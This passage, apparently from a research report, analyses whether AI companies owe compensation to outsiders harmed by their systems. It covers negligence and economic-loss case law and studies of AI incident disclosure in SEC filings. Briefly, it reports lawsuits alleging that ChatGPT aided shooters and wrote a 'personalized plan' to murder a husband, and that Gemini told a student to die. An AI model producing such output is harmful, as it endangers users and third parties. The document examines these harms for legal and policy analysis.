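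The shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 has led to a similar dispute. OpenAI argues that it could not have foreseen the attack and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The plaintiff, whose husband died in the attack, argued in October 2026 that constitutional free speech protections do not shield OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, another Florida case, a federal judge declined in May 2025 to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech at that early stage of the case. The boy who died in that case had used the chatbot himself, so the ruling does not settle what a company owes to strangers.

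A suit from November 2026 may fit *Tarasoff* better in one respect, because the alleged target was one identifiable person. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes an allegation that ChatGPT wrote a North Carolina woman a "personalized plan" for murdering her husband.

The two shooting cases suggest that companies may have an incentive not to monitor their users, because what they find could make them liable. In the Florida case, OpenAI can argue that it did not know about the danger. That is harder in the Tumbler Ridge case, because its own monitoring had found the account. A&O Shearman see a similar problem in the taskforce's view that a developer who issues safety updates may be more likely to have assumed a duty of care, which could deter developers from issuing them. They think the fear of liability for *not* issuing updates will probably outweigh this deterrent. The same may be true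 of monitoring, but only if courts are willing to penalise a company for failing to monitor.

### Proof and the size of the bill

Even when a company owed a stranger a duty and clearly breached it, the stranger has to show that the injury would not have happened without the breach. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI says that the shooter complained about ChatGPT's newer model, said she would use other AI tools, and then used ChatGPT over 90% less. If another chatbot would have given her the same help, or she did not need it, OpenAI can argue that its conduct made no difference.

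Causation is hardest to prove when a system raises a risk that already existed. Suppose a navigation app sends more traffic through a residential area, and the number of pedestrians hit there rises from 10 a year to 15. The app caused five of the 15 injuries, but nobody can tell which five. Each pedestrian has a one-in-three chance of being among them, and civil courts require more than one in two. Without other evidence, all 15 lose, and the company pays for none of the five injuries it caused. If the number had risen to 21, each pedestrian would have an 11-in-21 chance, or 52%. All of them could then win, and the company could have to pay for 21 injuries when it had caused 11.

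Courts can soften this rule. Mandagere cites *Keefe v. Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), in which the judges treated a claimant's evidence generously because the defendant's own breach had made proof difficult. The taskforce suggests doing the same when a developer should have recorded a system's inputs but did not. Experts could also rerun the system with different inputs or safeguards. In *Fairchild v. Glenhaven* (2002), scientists could not establish which employer's asbestos had caused a worker's cancer, and the court held it was enough that each employer had materially increased the risk. The taskforce thinks AI's opacity might also lead courts to approach causation differently in some cases.

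A court can reduce damages if the injured person was partly at fault. The taskforce's examples of such fault are users who ignore instructions or fail to step in when errors appear. Strangers have one advantage over users, because they are not given instructions to follow.

The amount a company pays also depends on things other than the severity of the injury. In England, the fixed award for bereavement has been £15,120 since 2020. Dependants can also claim for lost financial support, but killing someone with no dependants may still cost a company far less than leaving them in need of lifelong care. Damages also vary by country. Canada's Supreme Court capped damages for pain and suffering at C$100,000 in 1978, a limit that rises with inflation, while American juries can award much more. OpenAI argues that the Tumbler Ridge claims belong in British Columbia, as Proctor reported in *OpenAI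 asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Moving the cases there could reduce what the company pays.

A manufacturer of cars or delivery robots therefore has good reason to treat strangers' injuries as a large cost of its own, especially where juries can add punitive damages. A chatbot company whose users hurt other people cannot yet estimate that cost reliably. If judges accept OpenAI's arguments, the company may face little more than legal fees and bad publicity when a user kills someone, but if they don't, one shooting could lead to dozens of expensive trials. Until courts decide, a ranking based on the company's expected costs will depend more on its lawyers' predictions than on how many people its users might hurt.

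## Why strangers rarely recover purely financial losses

The bookshop's lost sales are a pure economic loss, because the chatbot's mistake injured nobody and damaged no property. In Britain, the United States and other common-law countries, carelessly causing a stranger that kind of loss is usually not a tort, so the company behind the chatbot would probably owe the shop nothing.

Under the first section of the economic harm volume of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, people have "no general duty" to avoid unintentionally causing others financial loss. American courts ordinarily do assume a duty of care for bodily injury and property damage. Ward Farnsworth, who drafted the volume, wrote in his 2016 article *The Economic Loss Rule* that a claimant has to establish a duty to avoid financial loss on some particular ground, but that judges should approach new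 kinds of case with "agnosticism" rather than a presumption against liability. That approach leaves a little room for claims about chatbots. In practice, judges are often less neutral, and California judges describe recovery for purely financial losses as the exception.

### Two rules that share a name

Lawyers use "economic loss rule" for two rules. One holds people who have a contract to its terms. In Farnsworth's example, a seller carelessly but honestly assures a buyer that a house's septic system works, and it doesn't. The buyer can sue for breach of contract but not for negligence. The negligence claim is barred even if the contract's time limit for complaints has passed, because allowing it would make the limit meaningless. Farnsworth uses the name only for this rule.

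The other rule usually prevents strangers from recovering purely financial losses. If a careless trucker destroys a low bridge, a restaurant on the far side loses customers. The bridge's owner can sue the trucker, but the restaurant can't. A business that pays for a chatbot and loses money because of the chatbot's mistakes at least has whatever remedy its contract provides, but the bookshop, like the restaurant, has no contract.

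Some claimants have no contract with the defendant but belong to the same chain of contracts. In *LAN/STV v. Martin K. Eby Construction Company, Inc* (Supreme Court of Texas, 2014), a builder found that 80% of an architect's drawings for a light rail line had to change, and calculated its loss at nearly $14 million. Builder and architect each had a contract with the transit authority but none with each other. The court rejected the builder's negligence claim because it regarded contracts as the better way to allocate such risks. Farnsworth notes that many other states would have let the builder sue. A firm that builds an app on another company's AI model, bought through a cloud provider, is in much the same position as the builder, while the bookshop is outside the chain.

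### A power cut in Birmingham

The leading English case is the Court of Appeal's *Spartan Steel and Alloys Ltd. v Martin & Co (Contractors) Ltd* (1972). Contractors digging up a road carelessly cut the cable that supplied a steel factory a quarter of a mile away. The factory, which worked around the clock, lost power for 14 hours. To stop the metal in its furnace from solidifying, the staff melted it with oxygen and poured it out, which made it worth much less. The factory also lost the chance to process four more batches, or "melts". The contractors admitted negligence and disputed only how much they owed.

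| Loss | Amount | Court of Appeal's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to the metal in the furnace | £368 | Recoverable as property damage |
| Profit on that metal | £400 | Recoverable because it followed from the damage |
| Profit on four later melts | £1,767 | Not recoverable |

The trial judge had awarded all three sums, £2,535 in total. The Court of Appeal cut this to £768, about 30% of what the factory had lost.

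Lord Denning, in the majority, treated the question as one of policy. He saw power cuts as a hazard that everyone faces and that most people deal with by working harder the next day. He expected claims for lost production to be numerous and hard to check, and he preferred that many people bear small losses rather than one contractor bear the total. He also pointed out that the electricity boards were not liable for this kind of loss.

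Lord Justice Edmund Davies dissented. The contractors could have foreseen the £1,767 as easily as the £400, and both losses followed directly from the severed cable. The only difference was that some metal happened to be in the furnace when the power failed, which he thought had nothing to do with legal principle.

In a modern version, a robot crashes into an electrical cabinet and cuts the power to the bookshop and café next door. The café can recover the value of its melted ice cream and the profit it would have made on it, but neither business can recover for customers who stay away because the lights are off. A company that estimates only its legal exposure would count the ice cream and leave out both businesses' lost trade.

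### Robins Dry Dock and Ultramares

An older American case, *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), applied the same rule. A dry dock carelessly damaged a steamship's propeller, and the charterers who had hired the ship lost the use of it during the repair. The US Supreme Court rejected their claim against the dock. Justice Holmes reasoned that damaging one person's property does not make the wrongdoer liable to someone who merely had a contract with the owner. He wrote that "the law does not spread its protection so far." The Supreme Court of Texas observes that the charterers' loss was readily foreseeable, but so were the losses of the charterers' own clients, and so on down the line.

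*Ultramares v. Touche* (1931) concerned an inaccurate statement rather than physical damage. A firm of accountants certified the balance sheet of a rubber importer that was actually insolvent. The accountants supplied 32 copies, knowing that the importer would show them to lenders but not knowing which lenders. Ultramares lent money relying on the balance sheet and lost it. Judge Cardozo, writing for New York's highest court, would not let Ultramares recover for negligence, because accountants might then face liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He left open a claim for fraud.

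A chatbot's answer is like the balance sheet in *Ultramares* because its author cannot know who will act on it. But the lender in that case had at least read the balance sheet, while the bookshop's owner loses money because other people believed an answer she never saw.

### Liability without limit

Cardozo's worry is still the main reason for the rule. A badly driven car threatens only people nearby, but one careless statement can cost thousands of people money, and their losses can cause losses for people who depend on them. Limiting liability to foreseeable losses wouldn't exclude these later losses, since anyone can foresee that a bookshop with fewer customers will order fewer books.

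In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the Supreme Court of California unanimously rejected claims from businesses that had lost customers because of a four-month leak from a gas storage site near Los Angeles. About 15,000 people had moved out of the area. Restaurants, pharmacies, a day care centre and a martial arts school sued on behalf of all businesses within five miles. The judges saw no reason to compensate a business 4.9 miles away but not one 5.1 miles away, or to compensate businesses but not employees who had lost wages. They also could not find an end date for the losses, because the businesses said that trade had never recovered. Limiting claims to businesses that had closed during the leak would have encouraged shops to shut when they could have stayed open.

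This reasoning is weaker for the chatbot that wrongly reported 200 shops as closed. The victims are the shops it named, and the company could identify them from its logs. A court could let those shops recover their losses and still refuse claims from their landlords and suppliers. New Jersey's highest court took a similar approach in *People Express v. Consolidated Rail* (1985), after a railway fire closed an airport terminal for 12 hours. The court let an airline based there claim its lost income because the railway had reason to know that a particular, identifiable group would suffer. But almost all courts elsewhere have declined to follow that decision. The Supreme Court of California expressly left open whether the line-drawing problems would persist in cyberspace.

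Cardozo's worry is much more persuasive when a widely used AI model goes offline for a day. Thousands of businesses may depend on it, often without knowing, and their customers and staff also lose money. The developer's logs would not be enough to identify everyone affected.

Farnsworth adds that denying most claims does less harm when a better-placed claimant can sue. The bridge's owner can sue, which gives truckers a reason to be careful even though the restaurant gets nothing. The gas company likewise told the court that 50,000 people were claiming for property damage, that it had spent about $450 million on remedial measures, and that it was paying local authorities another $120 million. A false closure notice damages nobody's property, so if the shop cannot sue for its lost sales, there may be no one else to put legal pressure on the company responsible for the notice.

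### Contracts and insurance

Another reason for the rule is that people can often protect themselves against financial loss. Most such losses arise from a transaction, such as buying a house or investing in a company, and the buyer can inspect what is on offer, negotiate a guarantee or walk away. Insurance is also a better substitute for a lawsuit when the loss is financial, because money makes up for lost money more completely than for a lost leg. Victims may also be able to buy insurance more cheaply than the wrongdoer, because a shop knows roughly what a month's sales are worth, while an insurer can hardly set a premium for a company that might owe money to anyone.

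The argument about transactions applies to a business that signs up for an AI service, but not to the bookshop, which never chose to deal with the chatbot company and had no chance to bargain. The bookshop's owner knows what she could lose, but she does not know how often the chatbot makes mistakes and can do little to prevent them.

Insurance would help her only if a policy covered the loss, and the Supreme Court of California admitted that many business interruption policies might not cover losses like those from the gas leak. The court hoped insurers would see an opportunity to sell such coverage, but the shops would then pay the premiums. The chatbot company's costs would not change unless the insurers could sue it, and an insurer that takes over a shop's claim usually has no better rights than the shop had.

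When Lord Denning spoke of working harder the next day, he also assumed a short interruption that everybody notices. A shop can sometimes make up for one evening without power, but not for several weeks in which customers stayed away without the owner knowing.

### One shop's loss, another's gain

Another reason, economists have suggested, is that one business's loss is often another's gain. Suppose the false closure notice costs the bookshop $5,000 in profit, and its customers buy the same books from a rival, which earns an extra $5,000. If the customers' extra travel and annoyance amount to $600, society as a whole loses only that $600. Making the chatbot company pay $5,000 would then give it too strong an incentive to prevent such errors.

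Farnsworth gives this argument little weight, because courts haven't relied on it and also care about unjust transfers of wealth. The argument fails on its own terms if customers buy nothing, or if the shop closes for good, which is a loss to the town. It is also awkward if customers switch to a shopping service run by the chatbot company, which would profit from its own mistake.

The argument raises a difficulty for third-party-centred classifications. A scheme that adds up the losses of everyone harmed would record $5,000, while one that measures the net effect on society would record $600. Both figures are correct, but a regulator who compared them without knowing that they measure different things would think one scheme covered a failure about eight times as serious.

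### People who rely on a statement

The most important exception protects people whom the defendant invited to rely on its words. In *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1963), an advertising agency wanted to know whether a client could pay its bills. The client's bank gave a favourable reference, but the client went into liquidation and the agency lost about £17,000. The House of Lords accepted that someone who gives information to a person relying on their skill can owe a duty of care, even if there is no contract and the loss is purely financial. The agency still lost its case because the bank had given the reference "without responsibility".

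American courts recognise a similar claim for negligent misrepresentation, but only for statements made to a limited audience for a limited purpose. An accountant who prepares an audit for a particular investor can be liable to that investor, while a newspaper that misprints a share price is not liable to its readers. Farnsworth concedes that this is arguably perverse, since the mistake that reaches more people creates no liability. The defence is that a newspaper facing thousands of claims might stop printing prices. A chatbot answers one person at a time but may give thousands of people the same wrong answer, so a court could plausibly compare it to either the accountant or the newspaper.

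The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's 2026 statement on AI harms covers false statements by chatbots. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* notes that English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts. An AI is not a legal person, so the claimant has to show that a person or company made or adopted the false statement. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce thinks a developer is unlikely to count as making a statement to the chatbot's users. A business that presents a chatbot as speaking with its authority, for example in customer service, is more likely to be responsible. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* adds that courts should look for carelessness in the chatbot's design, testing and deployment rather than in the wording of one answer.

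A company that only passes on AI-generated output, and says so, is probably not responsible for its accuracy, although it may still make implied promises about how it developed or tested the tool. A disclaimer could therefore protect the chatbot company much as the bank's did in *Hedley Byrne*. It would reduce the company's legal exposure, but it would not bring back the shop's customers unless they took the warning seriously.

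The bookshop could not bring this kind of claim even if the chatbot had no disclaimer, because the shop did not rely on the answer. Air Canada's passenger could recover in 2024 because he had bought a ticket after reading what the airline's chatbot told him. The people who read that the bookshop had closed might in theory have a claim, but they only missed a visit to the shop.

### False statements about the victim

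A few legal rules protect the person a statement describes. In *Spring v. Guardian Assurance* (1994), the House of Lords held that a company owed a former worker a duty of care when writing his reference, and that he could claim for the job he lost because of it. Like the bookshop, he had not relied on the statement, but he had worked for the company that wrote it. The bookshop has no comparable relationship with the chatbot company.

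Defamation law also protects victims who have no contract with the publisher. The contractor Wolf River Electric can seek compensation from Google for lost business because being falsely linked to deceptive sales practices damages its reputation. Falsely saying that a shop has closed may cost the owner as much, but it doesn't obviously make anyone think worse of them. In the taskforce's view, an English claimant would also have to establish who "published" the chatbot's output. Slaughter and May report that liability could arise if a human reviewed the output or a business used the AI to publish statements to the public.

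A much closer precedent is *Ratcliffe v. Evans* (1892), in which a newspaper had falsely reported that an engineer and boilermaker had gone out of business. The Court of Appeal upheld an award of £120 for a general decline in trade, without requiring him to name the customers he had lost. That would solve one of the bookshop's problems of proof. But the tort, now called malicious falsehood, requires malice, such as knowing that the statement is false or not caring whether it is true, so an honest mistake is not enough. The shop might have a stronger case if it had told the company about the error and the company had not corrected it.

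Recovery is easier under German law. Section 824 of the Civil Code covers false factual statements that endanger a person's credit or livelihood, and a speaker who should have known the truth can be liable. French law has no separate rule against recovering pure economic loss, though claimants still have to prove fault, causation and a definite loss. A company could therefore owe a substantial sum in Germany or France for a false answer that might cost it nothing in England.

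### Whether corrupted data is damaged property

Suppose another company's AI agent overwrites the bookshop's customer orders. If the records are property, the shop, like the steel factory with metal in its furnace, can claim for restoring them and for the profit on the lost orders. If they are not property, the shop has suffered a pure economic loss.

Courts have not settled whether harm to data or software counts as physical damage to property, and two American insurance cases reached conflicting answers. In *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000), a power cut had wiped custom settings from a distributor's computers, and a federal judge in Arizona held that "physical damage" included the loss of use and functionality. In *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003), a federal appeals court held that data and software were not tangible property, although the computers holding them were.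 Both courts were interpreting insurance policies, so neither decision settles what a stranger can recover in negligence.

In *Your Response v. Datateam* (2014), the English Court of Appeal held that a database was not something a company could physically possess and withhold until its customer paid. A claimant could argue instead that changing data alters the disk on which it is stored. The same court accepted that argument in a criminal case against a hacker, *R v. Whiteley* (1991), but by then Parliament had passed a computer misuse law that restricted the argument's use. The UK's Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 lets courts recognise new kinds of digital property, but it was aimed mainly at assets such as crypto-tokens and does not settle whether a shop's order records qualify.

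### Data breaches and software outages

A data breach usually copies data without damaging it, so claimants have to establish a duty that covers financial loss. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), thieves stole the personal data of about 62,000 current and former employees of a medical centre and used some of it to file false tax returns. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that the employer had a duty to store the data with reasonable care, and that the economic loss rule did not bar the claim. The employees were not strangers to the employer, which had required them to provide the data.

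Banks that had to replace stolen payment cards have had mixed results in court. After thieves took the details of about 2.4 million cards from the supermarket chain Schnucks, a federal appeals court rejected the banks' claims in 2018, partly because the card networks' contracts already dealt with such losses. In 2013, another federal appeals court, applying New Jersey law, let banks proceed with a negligence claim against the payment processor Heartland because they formed an identifiable class, which is the test from *People Express*. In the European Union, data protection law gives individuals a right to compensation for financial and other damage when a company breaks the rules on handling their personal data, but that right would not help a shop whose opening hours a chatbot got wrong.

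In the best-known outage, in July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines, a CrowdStrike customer, estimated its loss at $500 million, but CrowdStrike said their contract limited its liability to a few million dollars. In May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed Delta to pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass, which could overcome such a limit if Delta proves them. Delayed passengers, who had no contract with CrowdStrike, also sued. A federal judge in Texas dismissed their suit in 2025 because federal airline law overrode their state-law claims, so the ruling does not settle how the economic loss rule applies to outages.

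The outage also casts doubt on the argument that victims can insure themselves. Parametrix, an insurer, estimated that the largest American companies other than Microsoft lost $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of it. A small shop is unlikely to have more cover than companies of that size.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

Directive 2024/2853, which treats software as a product, makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage:

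- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes

A claimant who has suffered one of these harms can also recover the financial losses that follow from it, much as the steel factory recovered the profit on its spoiled metal. Pure economic loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability on their own.

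| Event | Likely result under the directive |
|---|---|
| A defective robot injures the bookshop's owner | Covered, including lost earnings |
| The robot breaks the shop's window | Not covered if the owner uses the premises only for business |
| A defective AI assistant erases the owner's family photographs | Covered, including the cost of restoring them |
| The assistant erases the shop's order records | Not covered |
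| A chatbot says the shop has closed | Not covered |

The directive thus settles the question about corrupted data for individuals but not for businesses. It also treats software, but not information, as a product. Under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2021 that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because it printed harmful advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. Lawyers may argue about whether a chatbot's answer is information or the output of defective software, but even if the bookshop won that argument, its lost sales would not be on the directive's list of compensable damage. National negligence laws still apply alongside the directive, so a business may have a claim under German law that the directive does not give it.

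### Losses missing from a company's legal exposure

A company operating in a common-law country could leave most of the following out of an estimate of its legal exposure:

- sales that a business loses because of a careless but non-defamatory error about it
- wages that the business's staff lose as a result, and the losses of its suppliers and landlord
- trade that nearby businesses lose when an accident closes a street or drives residents away
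- production lost in an outage, beyond the profit on goods that the outage physically damaged

It should be more careful with a stranger's corrupted business records, because a court might treat them as property. It should also be more careful with errors that it knows about and leaves uncorrected.

These omissions are poor evidence of how large the losses are. Farnsworth calls the idea that financial harm is "only money" mostly nonsense, since a serious financial loss can be far worse than a minor injury. The Supreme Court of California acknowledged that its rule allows claims for slight physical injuries but excludes "devastating purely economic losses", and called the rule "only the least-worst" available. The judges were deciding which claims courts could handle fairly and at reasonable cost, which is a different question from which failures a company should fix first.

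Courts may even become less willing to allow claims as the total loss grows. The 200 shops in the example lose $2 million in all, and a judge might be persuaded that the group is small enough to compensate. If the chatbot reports 20,000 shops as closed and each loses the same amount, the total is $200 million, and the fear of unlimited liability becomes a stronger reason to reject every claim. A ranking based on legal exposure could then place the larger failure no higher than the smaller one.

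Legislators can allow strangers to recover these losses. After oil spills, the US Congress and California's legislature both gave people who depend on natural resources a right to claim lost profits, in California's case without proof of fault. A company that had never recorded outsiders' lost sales could not estimate what a similar law for AI failures would cost it.

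## Whether harms to outsiders appear in company risk disclosures

Besides lawsuits, a company that harms outsiders can face fines from regulators, lost customers and bad press. If these pressures work as defenders of organization-centred ranking expect, companies should include harms to outsiders among the risks they report to investors. Researchers can check this because companies listed in the United States have to publish those risks.

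### Financial, impact and double materiality

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires the companies it regulates to describe their material risks in the "Risk Factors" section of their annual reports. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the company's shares. This test is called financial materiality. Under impact materiality, a company must disclose risks that matter to the people its activities affect, even if those risks never cost the company anything. Double materiality combines the two tests, and the European Union's sustainability reporting rules use it.

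Under financial materiality, the chatbot company would disclose false closure notices only if they might cost it enough to interest investors, whereas the shops' losses alone could justify disclosure under impact materiality.

Defenders of financial materiality likewise expect that harms to others will eventually affect the company's finances, and that a report written for investors will therefore cover them. Supporters of impact materiality reply that some harms never do, and that publicity can itself make companies more careful. Allmendinger and colleagues cite evidence that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings.

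### Matching incidents to filings

Allmendinger and colleagues tested the financial argument on the 9,001 incidents in their combined database. Two incidents from November 2024 illustrate the method. In one, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors about "harmful content" from AI and repeated the warning in its next annual report, so the researchers count the incident as disclosed. In the other, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. Alphabet mentioned no risk of this kind in either report, so they count that incident as undisclosed. Like the bookshop, the outlets lost trade because of what a search company's software showed other people.

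The researchers assigned each incident one of the 24 risk types in the MIT AI Risk Repository, such as discrimination or false information. They then collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed a system involved in at least one incident. They found 7,495 passages about AI in the risk sections of the annual and quarterly reports, and 2,367 of these described a harm that fitted one of the 24 types. They compared each incident's risk type with the company's filings in force when the incident began and with its next regular filing. They also counted an incident as disclosed afterwards if the company reported it in a current filing, a notice that companies send between regular reports.

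An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, did the main labelling and had to support every label with a quotation. A person independently labelled 100 incidents and 100 passages. Cohen's kappa, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, was 0.92 for incidents and 0.89 for passages.

Only 1,901 incidents involved an SEC-registered company with filings both before and after the event. For 845 of these (44.5%), the company disclosed the risk type both before and afterwards. For 99 (5.2%), it disclosed the type only afterwards, and for seven, only beforehand. For the remaining 950 (50%), it did not disclose the type at either time.

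The researchers call the disclosed half an upper bound, because a match requires only the same type of harm. They checked 94 of the incidents that had disclosure both before and after. In 89 of them, the matching passage described the harm that had occurred, but in 43 of those 89 it did so only in general terms. Alphabet's warning, for example, lists "inaccuracies" among the possible problems with its AI. If Alphabet has kept that word, the false closure notice in Willoughby would probably count as disclosed, although no investor could learn from the warning that small shops were losing customers.

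### What companies disclosed and what they left out

Companies disclosed the risk type of 67% of the 796 system failures, which include errors, malfunctions and attacks on AI systems. They did so for only 2% of the 169 social system harms, the researchers' term for damage to the information people share, to democratic processes or to the distribution of power. Companies disclosed none of the 65 incidents that damaged the information ecosystem.

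The undisclosed share also rose with the breadth of the harm, from 41% when the victim was an individual or an organization to 53% for a group of people and 78% for society. These percentages don't isolate harm to third parties, because some victims were the companies' own users or workers. The student was using Gemini, and in one undisclosed case, 24 Amazon workers went to hospital after a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent.

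Even when companies disclosed a risk, they often described it as a risk to themselves. Of the 951 incidents with a disclosure before or after the incident, 525 had at least one matching passage that mentioned harm to somebody other than the company. For 365, the passages mentioned only harm to the company, through liability, fines, lost revenue or a damaged reputation. OWASP's entry on misinformation similarly presents injured patients as the cause of a lawsuit.

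Allmendinger and colleagues attribute the pattern to whether victims can cost the company money. People who suffer discrimination or lose their privacy can complain, sue or stop using the product, whereas damage to public debate rarely gives any one person a claim. The figures partly fit, since between 55% and 64% of discrimination and privacy incidents went undisclosed, compared with nearly all social system harms. But only 63 of the 169 social system harms affected society as a whole. The rest affected a narrower victim, such as a group or an organization, and companies omitted them almost as often. The Turkish outlets could presumably count their lost readers, but identifiable victims also need a way to make the company pay, and the law often gives them none for purely financial losses.

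Fraud fits this explanation better. Forty-two percent of incidents involving fraud, scams or manipulation went undisclosed. In most of them, a user or other outsider had misused the company's AI system, for example to run deepfake advertisements on Facebook. The victims bore the loss, and US law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post.

Company size complicates all of these comparisons. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk type before only eight of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of its 72, even though the researchers think these incidents harmed both companies. A likely reason is that one incident makes little difference to a company that large. If the chatbot company were as big as Alphabet, it could pay the 200 shops their full $2 million and investors wouldn't need to know. A risk's absence from a filing therefore doesn't prove that the outsider's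 loss didn't also harm the company, or that its staff ranked the failure low.

### Testing the gap between system failures and social harms

Companies vary in how many risk types they disclose, and some disclose none. If system failures happened mostly at companies that disclose many risk types, and social system harms at companies that disclose none, the gap in disclosure between the two would mostly reflect differences between the companies. The researchers tested for this by shuffling the risk types among each company's incidents in the same year and matching them to the filings again, 1,000 times.

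Suppose a company had two incidents of false answers and two of disinformation in one year, and had warned investors only about false answers. Its prior disclosure rate would be 100% for false answers and 0% for disinformation. If the types were shuffled many times among the four incidents, each incident would carry the disclosed type about half the time, so both groups would have the same rate. In the real data, shuffling produced prior disclosure rates of 54% for system failures and 29% for social system harms, compared with actual rates of 62% and 1%. Differences between companies therefore account for part of the gap, but not for the near absence of prior disclosure for social system harms.

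The gap in prior disclosure was similar among the 13 companies that had both system failures and social system harms, at 52 percentage points compared with 61 overall. Alphabet had disclosed 66% of its system failures beforehand and none of its social system harms. The figures were 61% and 4% at Meta, and 60% and 0% at Microsoft.

The result is more sensitive to how finely the researchers divide the risks. When they used the repository's seven broad domains instead of its 24 types, the undisclosed share of social system harms fell from 98% to 58%, while that of system failures stayed at 33%. The broad domains group damage to the information ecosystem with false information, so a warning about a chatbot's mistakes counts as a warning about both. The researchers reasonably prefer the narrower types, because a company that warns of wrong answers hasn't disclosed that its search engine might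 reduce newspapers' readership. The 2% disclosure rate for the narrower types means that companies seldom name these particular harms, though they may still mention society in general terms. Alphabet's filings, for example, say that some uses of AI "may have broad effects on society".

### The rise in disclosure since 2022

Disclosure has improved quickly for most harms, which is the study's best evidence for the view that harms to others eventually become company risks.

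| Incidents | Undisclosed earlier | Undisclosed later |
|---|---|---|
| All matched incidents | 68% (2022) | 26% (first half of 2026) |
| System failures | 61% (2016–19) | 19% (2024–26) |
| Representational harms | 85% (before 2024) | 3% (since 2024) |
| Social system harms | 99% (before 2024) | 96% (since 2024) |

Representational harms are discriminatory or toxic outputs that reinforce a social group's low standing. They often hurt people outside the company. Disclosure of these harms to investors appears to have risen sharply since 2023, when it might have seemed that companies would never report them. The later data cover only 62 incidents, all but two of them disclosed, but the increase is too large to dismiss.

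*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2025) examined more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies and found the same general rise. The share of companies that mentioned an AI risk grew from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Legal and competitive risks were the most common, and many of the descriptions were generic.

The timing suggests that companies were responding more to AI's new prominence than to people they had harmed. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 972 cases in which a company began disclosing a risk type. Of these, 94% came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT, and 27% came in the first quarter of 2024. Only 6% followed an incident of the same type at the same company within the previous year. When an incident exposed a risk type that the company had not disclosed, the company added it afterwards 9% of the time.

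New laws may have contributed. The EU's Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, and the AI Act entered into force a year later. The researchers cannot separate the effects of these laws from that of ChatGPT, but they think the simultaneous rise across many risks points to a common shock rather than any one rule. Broad outside pressure could therefore have changed what companies disclose, but the record gives little evidence that companies recognise a harm because the outsiders it affected pressed them to.

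Risk disclosures can also become less informative when most companies make them. According to research that Allmendinger and colleagues cite, companies' warnings about cybersecurity were once associated with later breaches. The link weakened after SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to include such warnings whether or not they were especially exposed. If every annual report warned about biased AI, there would be fewer undisclosed incidents, but readers could not tell from the warnings which companies' systems were biased.

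### What companies file after an incident

In 845 cases, the company's filings discussed the relevant risk both before and after the incident. The company left the passage unchanged in 45% of these cases and changed the text without adding anything about the risk in another 44%. Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 of all 1,901 cases (1.7%).

Some companies seem to have dropped risks from their disclosures because a lawsuit had ended. Four of the seven such removals followed settled lawsuits. Meta, for example, had told investors about privacy litigation, including a settlement over face recognition on Facebook, but it dropped the passage from its annual report of February 2022 and mentioned no other AI privacy risk. A few months earlier, advocacy groups had reported that its advertising systems were still collecting data from users under 18. These few cases fit the idea that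 companies track their own legal exposure, which can end while the harm continues.

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, studied the same question with a stricter standard. They took 307 incidents involving 21 companies and searched each company's filings from the 12 months after the incident. They found a description of the specific incident in four cases (1.3%) and a related legal consequence in three more. For 278 others, the company had published general language about that class of technology or harm, but the language matched both the technology and the harm in only 84 cases.

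The seven cases that companies disclosed to investors mostly involved large sums or legal proceedings. Zillow, a property company, reported about $304 million in charges for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring adjustment connected with the suspension of Cruise, its self-driving car business. None of the 57 errors by generative AI, the category that would include the bookshop's case, led to such a disclosure, and neither did any of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or harmful content.

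Severity made no detectable difference to whether incidents appeared in the filings. Two of 42 severe incidents did, compared with four of 215 limited ones. With so few disclosures, the study would probably have missed even a threefold difference, so it cannot show that companies ignore severity.

Securities law gives companies some reason to keep their warnings general. Allmendinger and colleagues explain that investors cannot sue over a pure omission under the main anti-fraud rule, although the SEC can still enforce its disclosure requirements. A company that describes a risk as hypothetical after it has already happened may be misleading investors, and Facebook paid $100 million in 2019 to settle SEC charges of this kind. Neither study accuses companies of breaking the law by leaving incidents out, and an incident can be terrible for its victim without being material to an investor.

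The legal purpose of filings may not be the whole explanation, because developers also overlook some harms in documents not written for investors. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) studied model cards, the descriptions developers publish alongside AI models. From 64,116 cards with a section on risks, they extracted 2,863 distinct risks and compared them with recorded incidents. Malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share of incidents, but developers paid little attention to fraud and manipulation, so changing the legal test for a company's annual report would not by itself make its engineers consider the victims of scams.

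### Whether investors punish the company

Share prices can also show whether harm to outsiders hurts the company, because investors can react to costs that don't appear in any filing. Researchers usually compare a company's share price after bad news with the price they would have expected given how the rest of the market moved.

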